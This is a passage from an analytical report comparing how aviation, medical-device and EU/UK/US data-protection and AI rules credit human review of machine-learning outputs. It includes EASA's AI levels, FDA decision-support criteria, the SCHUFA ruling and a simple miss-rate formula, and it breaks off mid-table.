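ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, which will contain requirements. According to the project proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, industries find AI hard to adopt because existing standards do not cover it comprehensively. The committee has since split what began as a single document into parts, with the requirements in Part 1 and examples of application in Part 3. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of Part 3 on 11 April 2026, so that part was still some way from publication. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* states that engineers are to use Part 1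 together with the functional safety standards for their industry. SILs and ASILs would therefore remain in place, along with their different rules on credit for people.

### EASA's AI levels

In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper describes what EASA expects to ask of companies seeking approval, though EASA stresses that it is not yet definitive guidance. The paper classifies AI systems by which of Parasuraman and colleagues' four functions they perform and by the authority the user keeps. Authority here means the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

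| AI level | What the AI does | User's authority | Configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Helps the user acquire or analyse information | Full | Information-only |
| 1B, assistance | Helps the user choose between options | Full | Verified-proposal, if the AI recommends an option and the user must confirm it |
| 2A, cooperation | Decides and acts under the user's direction, or carries out the user's decision | Full | Final-decision if the AI decides, verified-proposal if it only acts on a confirmed proposal |
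| 2B, collaboration | Makes some decisions in relative independence, while the user can intervene in every action | Partial | Final-decision |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, while the user can override it for safety after an alert | Limited | Final-decision |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | Final-decision |

Level 2A shows why authority is a poor guide to whether anyone has reviewed a decision. In one of EASA's examples, a system decides to continue an automatic landing when the aircraft reaches the height at which the crew must either see the runway or climb away. EASA classes the pilot as having full authority because the pilot can still abort the landing. But the decision takes effect without prior review, and the pilot has only a few seconds to notice if it is wrong.

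Level 1B is also broader than the verified-proposal configuration because EASA includes systems that show only some of the possible options. If the safe option is missing from the list, a pilot can compare the others carefully and still choose an unsafe one.

Two rules limit how far a company can understate a system's level. The company must classify the system by its highest capability, even if the system seldom uses that capability, and must choose the higher level when in doubt. A system that can decide automatically is therefore at least Level 2A, even if pilots usually make the decision themselves.

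### Why an advisory system can be safety-critical

The assurance level comes from the safety assessment, in which engineers consider what would happen if the function failed. For aircraft equipment, DAL A corresponds to a catastrophic failure and DAL D to a minor one. The AI level does not determine the assurance level. EASA calls the AI level "rather independent from the criticality of the application" and adds that "a Level 1A application could be assessed as safety critical".

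One of EASA's use cases suggests how this could happen. Airlines inspect aircraft for corrosion at fixed intervals, although the actual risk depends on where an aircraft flies, which de-icing fluids it is exposed to and what cargo it carries. A model could use this data to predict corrosion in each area of each aircraft. If the model only reports its predictions to a maintenance engineer, EASA would classify it as Level 1A.

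EASA expects the predictions to justify postponing inspections in areas with little corrosion. If the model wrongly predicts little corrosion, the engineer may postpone the inspection that would have found it. The engineer has full authority, but cannot see the metal until the panel comes off. EASA does not assign an assurance level in this example, and the right one would depend on which part of the aircraft is corroding and what other inspections cover it.

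The two scales also affect the developer's work in different ways. The concept paper lists many objectives, such as defining the quality of the training data, testing how robust the model is, and giving the user clear explanations. The AI level determines which objectives apply, since some apply to every system and others only from Level 1B, 2A or 2B upwards. For example, EASA defines Level 2B by the ability to share an understanding of the situation with the user and to reallocate tasks in real time, so a Level 1A display needs neither.

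The assurance level then determines how strictly the developer must meet each objective. An objective may be optional at one level and required at another. At a third, someone other than the developer must also check the work. EASA calls this last condition independence, which is different from the independence of a reviewer's errors from the model's.

Adding a human decision-maker can therefore remove objectives that concern teamwork between the user and the AI. The work on the data and the model must still be just as rigorous, unless the safety assessment gives the system a lower assurance level.

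### The rule against reductions inside the component

EASA's strictest rule concerns the "AI/ML constituent", a defined group of hardware and software items that together support one function. At least one item contains a machine-learning model, and the others may prepare the model's inputs or process its outputs.

In ordinary aircraft development, engineers can lower the assurance levels of items if several independent items would have to fail before an accident. Under the industry standard ARP4754B, two independent items that protect against the same catastrophic failure can sometimes both be at DAL B. EASA does not allow this within an AI/ML constituent: "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents".

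If two neural networks in one constituent both detect obstacles on a runway, and the safety assessment assigns the constituent DAL C, the developer cannot lower both networks to DAL D on the grounds that each can catch the other's errors.

EASA also excludes the highest levels for now. If the model learned from labelled examples, as the track model did, EASA will accept only constituents with no items at DAL A or B. In air traffic management, which uses software assurance levels (SWALs), it excludes SWAL 1 and 2. This is stricter than the aircraft limit, because SWAL 2 is in the same column as DAL C in EASA's table. For models that learned from unlabelled data, EASA will accept only DAL D and SWAL 4, the lowest levels in the table.

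EASA says it set the limits because there is little experience of using its guidance in operation, and nobody has yet established acceptable ways to meet some of the hardest objectives. It plans to revisit the limits as experience grows.

The rule concerns how rigorously developers build each item, and they can still calculate how often the whole constituent will fail. EASA asks applicants to use a model's test results to make a cautious estimate of its failure probability, with a margin for data the model has not seen. They then analyse how the processing after the model changes that probability, which EASA expects it will usually lower. For example, a filter might discard an obstacle that appears in only one video frame. The filter can help the constituent meet a numerical target, but the model stays at the same assurance level.

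EASA points out that these estimates are averages. A model that performs well on average can still perform poorly in fog. EASA therefore wants applicants to identify the conditions in which errors are more common and, if they duplicate a function to make it more reliable, to check that the duplicates do not tend to fail together. A company that relies on a human reviewer would benefit from the same check, because fog obscures the image for both the model and the person.

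Some risk may remain because the developer cannot fully explain the model or meet every objective for its training. To address this risk, EASA suggests monitoring the output and switching to a conventional backup when something is wrong. It also suggests letting users turn the AI off so that wrong outputs do not distract them. EASA does not list human confirmation of each output among these measures.

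### Inspecting images of aircraft structures

Another of EASA's use cases closely resembles the track model. Maintenance staff warm a composite part, such as a rudder, and photograph it with an infrared camera. Damage changes how the material holds and conducts heat, so water trapped inside the part shows up in the image. A model would highlight suspicious areas and classify the type and severity of the damage. The inspector would then decide whether the part has no defects, has damage within permitted limits, or needs closer inspection or repair.

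EASA puts this system at Level 1B because the inspector makes the final decision and signs off the inspection. EASA expects the system to make results more consistent, because much maintenance happens at night and inspectors' attention varies over the day. The system could also show earlier repairs and the permitted size of damage at that location, which inspectors now look up in handbooks.

EASA recognises the danger of over-reliance. If the system marks a detail as sound, an inspector who trusts it may check less thoroughly than inspectors do today. Many of these inspections exist to find damage before it grows large enough to cause a catastrophic failure.

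EASA answers that as long as the person makes the final decision, these risks combine with human factors that safety management systems already cover. This is not very convincing, because those systems were developed around inspectors who search every image themselves, and the new tool would change that task. A company would need to find out how well inspectors detect damage that the model has marked as sound.

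The proposed test of the model is also limited. The aircraft manufacturer defines test pieces with artificial defects, and the organisation that uses the inspection equipment calibrates it against them. Similarly, EASA would have that organisation train the model on a data set the manufacturer defines, then show that the model classifies all the standard samples correctly. But a perfect score on 29 random samples would support only a claim of at least 90 per cent success, as it does for drivers. Artificial defects may also be easier to recognise than real ones.

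In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) described a much larger credit for human review when approved organisations, such as maintenance companies, use AI tools in their work. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's outputs, the tool may not need qualification, the formal demonstration that it is fit for its purpose. If people rely on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

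An inspector who examines each complete infrared image before seeing the model's markings comes close to full and independent verification. Checking only the highlighted areas falls short of this because it cannot find damage that the model missed. Examining every image in full saves little labour, so the company would gain mainly from the model finding defects that the inspector missed.

### Proposed rules in Europe and the FAA's approach

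EASA has started to turn its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA says the proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and should maintain the current level of safety.

The proposal keeps much of the concept paper's structure, including its coverage of AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Bailey reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA wants the proposal to prepare the industry for later requirements on AI that assists people (Level 1) or works in a team with them (Level 2). One change affects human review. Issue 02 listed over-reliance under ethics, together with emotional attachment and addictive behaviour, but in slides about the proposal, EASA moves it to human factors. That seems a better place,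 since over-reliance can be studied by testing how people work with a system.

A second proposal was due in 2026. It would complete the rulemaking task, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). For this step, EASA planned to work out what each area of aviation needs before that area can use the general framework. EASA's conference paper of September 2026 lists the first proposal among the agency's recent work but does not mention a second, which suggests that the second had not yet appeared.

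In June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to more automated systems and is open for comment until 12 August. Issue 03 explores Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The conference paper also describes a new Level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with a user or being linked to decisions. It states that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and calls for the human to have a workable role, with training, alerts and a way to recover from errors.

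The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes a less detailed approach, and its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) has no equivalent of EASA's AI levels. The FAA wants to fit AI into existing safety requirements where it can, and to start with lower-risk uses and learn from them. It distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from models that continue to learn in service. It also applies what it calls the safety continuum, under which an airliner needs more rigorous assurance than a small private aircraft.

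The FAA also asks people to avoid personifying AI and to treat it as a tool, whereas EASA writes of "human-AI teaming". The FAA's roadmap has no separate scale for the pilot's authority, so an American manufacturer would have to establish the value of a pilot's check through the ordinary safety assessment. This gives the manufacturer more freedom than EASA's scheme but less indication of what the FAA will accept.

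### Human oversight in AMLAS

AMLAS tells developers to consider people when they allocate the model's share of the system's safety requirements. A person who oversees the model or takes over if it fails can contribute to safety, as the ultrasonic probe does on the invented railway. AMLAS says the requirements should reflect this contribution and the human-factors problems that come with it, such as automation bias.

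The guidance gives no formula for this, but invented figures for the track model illustrate it. Suppose a dangerous crack turns up once in 100 hours of inspection, and the railway can tolerate one missed crack in 100,000 hours. Without an inspector, the model can miss at most one crack in 1,000. If an inspector catches nine in ten of the cracks the model misses, the model can miss up to one in 100.

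Suppose that automation bias reduces the inspector's catch rate to half. The model must then miss no more than one crack in 500. A railway that had assumed the higher catch rate would have approved a model that misses five times as many cracks as this limit allows.

The later steps depend on this assumption. Under AMLAS, developers derive more specific requirements for the model from its allocated share of the safety requirements, then choose data and tests to show that the model meets them. If the inspector's performance was overestimated, the model might be required to miss no more than one crack in 100 when the railway needs one in 500, and testing against that requirement would not reveal the error. Someone has to measure the inspector's performance with the model in use, and repeat the measurement if the workload or the model changes.

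### Where the two approaches are compatible

AMLAS deals with how much of a system's safety depends on the model. EASA's rule applies later, after the safety assessment has answered that question and given the constituent an assurance level. The developer then cannot give the items inside the constituent a lower level.

EASA defines the constituent as hardware and software, so a person is always outside it. The rule therefore does not prevent a safety assessment from taking human action into account. In air traffic management, European law includes people and procedures in its definition of the system that the provider must assess. For large aeroplanes, EASA's existing guidance, AMC 25.1309, allows credit for a crew's response to a failure if the response does not require exceptional skill or strength or endanger the crew's other safety tasks.

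| Argument for a lower level or requirement | EASA, Issue 02 | AMLAS |
|---|---|---|
| A conventional monitor outside the constituent catches some of the model's errors | Possible in the safety assessment | Possible when allocating requirements |
| A person catches some of the model's errors | Possible in the safety assessment, under the existing rules for that part of aviation | Possible, with allowance for automation bias |
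| Two models inside one constituent check each other | No reduction for either model | No fixed rule |
| The user has full authority | Affects the AI level, not the assurance level | Not enough without considering how people behave |

Companies can follow both if they take credit for the person once, in the safety assessment, and then develop everything in the constituent to the resulting assurance level. If they then lowered that level for the model because a pilot checks its output, they would break EASA's rule and probably also count the pilot's contribution twice.

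There are good arguments for EASA's caution. Models in the same constituent often share cameras and training data, so they may fail together, and a lower assurance level for each would leave fewer chances to find a common fault. A reviewer who catches wrong outputs also doesn't correct mistakes in the training data. But a developer who can show that two items are independent must still follow the rule, and the extra work may add little safety. EASA accepts this drawback while it has little experience to rely on.

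The temporary limit on high levels creates a harder conflict. Suppose an assessment puts a model's constituent at DAL B, which EASA will not yet accept. If the applicant can persuade EASA that pilots will reliably notice and correct the model's errors, the failure might be classed as less severe and the constituent might drop to DAL C, which would make the product eligible for approval. This gives the applicant a strong reason to be optimistic about pilots. The rule against reductions inside the constituent does not prevent this, because it applies only after the assessment has taken the pilots into account.

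## Medical-device rules and European law on who makes the decision

Medical software usually gives a doctor a diagnosis, a warning or a list of options rather than treating the patient directly, so regulators have had to decide how much the doctor's involvement should reduce the requirements on the software. European lawmakers have faced a similar problem with software that affects people's rights, such as credit scoring. In both fields, a company can save a lot of work by overstating the person's role, just as an aircraft manufacturer can by making optimistic assumptions about pilots.

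### The international grid for medical software

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a voluntary group of regulators. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) covers medical software that is not part of a hardware device and sorts it into four categories, from I (the lowest impact on patients) to IV. The category depends on the patient's condition and the role the software's output plays in the decision.

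| Role of the output | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | IV | III | II |
| Drives clinical management | III | II | I |
| Informs clinical management | II | I | I |

Software counts as treating or diagnosing if people or machines will act on its output immediately or soon. It drives clinical management if it guides the next step by helping with a diagnosis or treatment, or by picking out early signs of disease. It informs clinical management if its output triggers no immediate or near-term action, for example because it only lists the available treatments.

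A critical condition requires accurate or timely action to avoid death or long-term disability. A serious condition progresses more slowly and is often curable, but a mistake could still lead to an unnecessary biopsy or lasting damage. A non-serious condition needs only minor treatment.

Skin cancer software shows how a program's role affects its category. A program that analyses a skin lesion and diagnoses it as malignant or benign is in Category IV. One that takes pictures and tracks the lesion's growth to supplement the other information a doctor uses is in Category III. One that only lists treatments for melanoma would be in Category II. The disease is equally deadly in all three cases, but each change of role lowers the category by one, the same reduction as changing the condition from critical to serious.

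These roles do not match the three configurations. IMDRF's examples of Category IV include software that analyzes brain images so that doctors can choose a treatment for acute stroke. The doctor decides, but the software is in the same category as a program that starts the treatment itself. A rule that a doctor must confirm every output therefore does not by itself lower the category.

IMDRF instead gives some credit for human review when it classifies the patient's condition. It notes that time pressure in a critical condition can leave the user unable to reflect on the output, while slower conditions give the user a chance to detect a wrong recommendation. If patients use software for a serious condition without a specialist's support, IMDRF treats the condition as critical, which raises the category by one. A specialist's support avoids this increase, although nobody has to show how many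 errors specialists catch.

The manufacturer's statement of intended use determines the category, and software that covers several conditions gets the highest category that applies to any of them. A program also keeps its category when it becomes a module in a larger system, so a safeguard elsewhere in that system does not change its category. Some of the examples are debatable. A sound therapy for tinnitus is in Category III and software that helps place markers in lung tissue before surgery is in Category II, but many doctors would probably rank them the other way round.

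The grid is not a legal classification, and IMDRF says regulators would have to do more work before using it as one. IMDRF (2025) has since added guidance on software-specific risks.

### Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers can usually put class I software on the market on their own responsibility. From class IIa upwards, they need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that national authorities have authorised for the purpose. Rule 11 of the regulation sets the class for software:

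- Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in class IIa.
- It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration.
- Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
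- All other software is in class I.

Rule 11 has no equivalent of IMDRF's three roles. It covers any information that someone uses for a medical decision, and the worst effect of that decision sets the class. Under a literal reading of the rule, a program that ranks chemotherapy drugs for an oncologist would be in class III because a wrong choice could kill the patient, and the oncologist's judgement would not change the class.

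The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the member states, softened this reading. Its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019) matches IMDRF Category IV to MDR class III, Category III to class IIb, and Categories I and II to class IIa. Under the guidance, the program that ranks chemotherapy drugs falls in class IIa because it only informs the oncologist. But the guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Rule 11 means.

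Even with the guidance, the European scheme is stricter at the lower end. Software that only informs a doctor about a minor illness is in IMDRF's lowest category but still needs assessment by a notified body in Europe. The two schemes also rate similar products differently. IMDRF puts a program that analyses heart rate to help diagnose an irregular heartbeat in Category II. MDCG puts an app that detects abnormal heartbeats and guides a physician's diagnosis in class IIb, which corresponds to Category III.

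The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (published 16 December 2025) would change Rule 11. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that Commission official Al Khayat said the aim was to bring the classes closer to IMDRF's categories and avoid putting software with little effect on patients in high classes. Al Khayat added that putting a grid like IMDRF's into legal wording is "very complicated".

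Lawyers disagree about how much would change. Baker McKenzie expects lower classes for some software in *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), while Solicitors Journal expects almost all medical software to stay in class IIa or above in *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*. COCIR, the trade association for medical imaging and health software, warns in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that "inform" and "drive" are too open to interpretation. A manufacturer could lower its product's class by replacing one verb with the other in its statement of intended use.

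The European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026).

### When US law leaves decision support unregulated

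In the United States, a clinician's review can take software out of device regulation altogether. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets them in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a system such as an electrocardiograph.
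2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it for a decision about a patient.

The first criterion excludes most image models, however carefully a doctor checks their output. A program that measures a suspicious nodule on a scan is a device, but one that works from the radiologist's written report may not be.

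The fourth criterion is the closest thing in US law to a test of human review. FDA recommends that developers describe the intended users and patients, the required input data, and how they built and validated the algorithm, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies. It also recommends that the software warn the clinician when patient data are missing or corrupted.

One of FDA's examples is a program that lists treatment options for a patient with kidney failure. It identifies the clinical guidelines it follows and shows how the patient's data match their criteria. A doctor can check the guidelines to see whether the program applied them correctly.

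This is much harder with a neural network. The developer can describe its training data and report that it was right in 95 per cent of test cases, but the doctor still cannot tell whether it is right about this patient. FDA accepts machine learning as a general approach that developers may describe, so a summary of the method might satisfy the criterion without giving the doctor much to check.

FDA does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision meets the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. FDA adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. Software that searches a patient's records for signs of sepsis and alerts a nurse is therefore a device, even though the nurse and doctor decide what to do.

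The criterion concerns what the developer intends and makes possible. FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can review the recommendations in practice, but it does not require users to catch any particular share of errors. Human review can still reduce the requirements further here than under IEC 62304, because software that meets all four criteria is not regulated as a device, whereas IEC 62304 requires a specification and testing even for class A software.

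### What FDA changed in 2026

The FDA issued the guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing a 2022 version, and reissued it on 29 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, by the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), compares the new guidance with the 2022 version. The largest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation.

In 2022, FDA treated software as a device if it offered one specific answer or a risk score for a particular disease, because the third criterion covers support for a decision, not an instruction. FDA still says a specific output fails that criterion, but it now intends not to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The software remains a device in law, so FDA could later decide to enforce them.

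The FDA pairs each example of this policy with a similar product that it will continue to regulate. Two FDA officials give the reasons in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026).

| FDA does not intend to enforce | FDA continues to regulate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours | Criterion 4: too urgent |
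| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and medical history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Criterion 1: analyses a signal |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury | Criterion 4: too urgent |
| Drafts a diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Also analyses the image to produce the findings | Criterion 1: analyses an image |

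Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the pairs don't show how far ahead a program must predict to escape regulation. A developer whose program predicts whether a patient will have a heart attack within a month has little guidance on whether it is regulated.

The new policy also weakens one aid to review, the comparison of several options. A doctor shown only one option must think of the alternatives without help, and a program that wrongly identifies only one treatment as suitable will show only that treatment. FDA expects a professional to review, revise and finalise several of these outputs, as in the verified-proposal configuration, but it does not require evidence that professionals do so carefully.

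Other changes are smaller. FDA moved the discussion of urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, which has little practical effect because software must meet both. It also accepts shorter explanations of the algorithm and asks developers to put the most relevant information first. This may help busy clinicians, though it also suits companies that want to keep their methods secret.

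Gonzalez and Newberger find it unusual that FDA made changes of this size without asking for public comment, and wonder whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports that FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software the day after issuing these changes.

The same cancer software can now face very different requirements in different places.

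| Program | IMDRF | EU, under the MDCG guidance | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses a skin lesion from an image | IV | III | Device |
| Photographs a lesion and tracks its growth to support a doctor's diagnosis | III | IIb | Device |
| Ranks chemotherapy drugs for an oncologist | II | IIa | Not a device if it meets all four criteria |

The oncologist's review can exempt the drug-ranking program from all device requirements in the United States. In Europe, the manufacturer still needs a notified body to assess the program, even though the oncologist is equally good at catching errors in both places.

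### High-risk systems and exceptions in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to AI in general and places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which it defines in two ways. Article 6(1) covers a system that is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs third-party assessment under EU product law. Medical software in class IIa or above normally falls into this group, so Rule 11 also affects a product's status under the AI Act. Article 6(2) covers systems whose use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on asylum.

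Article 6(3) makes exceptions for the Annex III group only. A system escapes the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision, and does one of these things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by polishing the language of a letter.
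- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper review. It might compare a teacher's marks with that teacher's usual pattern.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or translating files.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these descriptions. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance or finances. A program that ranks job applicants therefore does not qualify for the exception for preparatory tools, even though a recruiter makes the final choice. A company that relies on an exception must document why it applies.

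The exception for completed work is sound because the person formed a judgement before seeing the machine's output. The exception for preparatory tasks is riskier. Suppose a program translates an asylum seeker's statement and gets the date of an arrest wrong. The official reads the translation carefully, notices that the date conflicts with another document and rejects the claim as unreliable. Reading the translation more carefully would not reveal the error. The official would have to read the original or ask an interpreter. The company would have to argue that such a translation does not materially influence the decision, but here it does.

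### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is not working properly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
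- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties cover some conditions that other rules leave out, especially the authority to disagree. Assigning oversight to an inspector who understands the track model but is not allowed to stop a train would not satisfy them.

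But Article 14 adds to a provider's other duties and does not reduce them. Article 15 separately requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and having someone supervise the output does not excuse a provider from meeting it. Article 14 also does not specify what share of errors the supervisor must catch. The requirement to be aware of automation bias is weak too, since someone can know about the bias and still follow a wrong output.

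The rule is more specific for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a station with a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this check if they consider it disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, which are among the most likely uses of such systems.

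The check should catch some false matches, though probably fewer than two independent reviewers would. Two faces that the model wrongly matches are likely to look alike, so the same pair can mislead both officers. The officers also cannot catch matches the model misses, because they never see those images.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

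The AI Act applies indirectly to cars, aircraft and railways. The EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for those industries, which is why EASA refers to the Act in its proposal. The Commission's proposal on medical devices would add them to this group.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. With a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

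On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice limited an argument that companies had been able to make for years, that Article 22 did not apply to them because someone else made the decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

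The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It interpreted "decision" broadly and relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring method under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank could not explain the method because it did not know it.

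SCHUFA's score formally belonged to the information-only configuration, but the Court looked at what the bank did with it. How often people follow an output is useful evidence, but it can be misread. An inspector who accepts 99 per cent of the track model's proposals may be approving them without checking, or the model may be right 99 per cent of the time. To find out which, the railway has to examine what the inspector did when the model was wrong.

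The ruling determines when Article 22 applies to the company that produces a score, and therefore that company's legal duties to the people it scores. It does not set a required accuracy for the score.

### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 explicitly defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

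If a bank employee signs every refusal that a credit score suggests without opening the applicant's file, the refusals would probably count as automated decisions under both the UK test and the SCHUFA ruling. The EU's data protection authorities took much the same view in guidelines they revised in 2018. They want the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data.

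The two approaches differ more when one company produces the score and another uses it. The UK test concerns the person's involvement in the decision, while the EU's SCHUFA ruling can make the producer of the score responsible too. British courts may consider that ruling but do not have to follow it.

EU law forbids solely automated decisions with significant effects unless one of the three exceptions applies. The UK allows most such decisions if the organisation informs people and lets them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A British company therefore has less to gain than an EU company from adding a token reviewer, although it could still avoid the safeguards that way.

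### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such rules can do harm. Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human input. Green first objects that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. They struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's output and may follow wrong advice or override correct advice.

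The second objection is that the policies then legitimise flawed systems. A government agency can defend a poor algorithm by saying an official makes the final decision, and its vendor can say the algorithm only gives advice. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on the official, who may have had little power to prevent it.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, even though the company kept its method secret from both judges and defendants. The court required warnings about the score's limits and said that the score must not determine the sentence. The judge's discretion thus became part of the justification for using the score.

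Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that justification before the agency could adopt the system. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because the agency could not count human review as a safeguard until it had tested it. Green does not recommend letting the algorithms decide without officials.

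One reply is that human oversight need not replace other safeguards. The AI Act also requires risk management, suitable data and accuracy, so a provider cannot legally excuse a poor model by pointing to a human reviewer. This reply answers Green's second objection better than the first. It is less persuasive for systems outside the high-risk category, because neither Article 14 nor these other duties apply to them.

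Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), point out that people have roles besides correcting errors. An official can explain a decision, take responsibility for it, or treat the person affected with dignity. These are good reasons to keep a person involved in asylum cases and criminal sentencing even if they catch few errors. But they do not justify a lower assurance level for the track model, because taking responsibility for a missed crack does not prevent a derailment.

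Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, and proposes designing institutions to allow for this, for example through collective decisions, limited terms of office and transparency. This is more promising than relying on one official's vigilance, but panel members can still make the same mistake if they all start from the same score. Green's demand for evidence would apply to the panel too, and the agency would have to test the panel on cases where the score is known to be wrong.

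## Calculating how much a human check is worth

The rules described so far give very different credit to the same reviewer, and few involve a calculation. The calculation is simple enough to do by hand and needs three figures: the share of real defects the model misses, the share of those misses the reviewer corrects, and the share of the model's correct warnings the reviewer dismisses.

### One formula for the three configurations

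Consider only the sections of the invented railway that have a dangerous crack. The model misses a share x of these cracks. After a miss, the inspector leaves the section open with probability a. After a correct alarm, the inspector still leaves it open with probability b. A crack therefore stays under traffic either because both missed it or because the inspector dismissed a correct alarm:

total miss rate = x·a + (1 − x)·b

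The catch rate is 1 − a, and the wrong-override rate is b.

| Configuration | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Final-decision | 1, because nobody reviews the output | 0 |
| Verified-proposal | How often the inspector confirms a wrong "keep open" | How often the inspector rejects a correct "close" |
| Information-only | How often the inspector overlooks a crack that the model did not outline | How often the inspector takes an outlined crack for something harmless |

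*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) derives the same formula for doctors who read X-ray images with the help of a computer. The formula holds even if the model influences the inspector, because a wrong "keep open" that makes the inspector less careful also raises *a*.

The total is a rate per dangerous crack, so the railway has to convert it to an hourly rate, as before, to compare it with a SIL.

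### Three inspectors and one model

All the numbers for the track model here are illustrative. Suppose the model misses 2 per cent of dangerous cracks, so x = 0.02. Three inspectors with different habits would give these results:

| a | b | Missed by both | Correct alarms dismissed | Total miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no inspector) | 0 | 0.0200 | 0 | 0.0200 |
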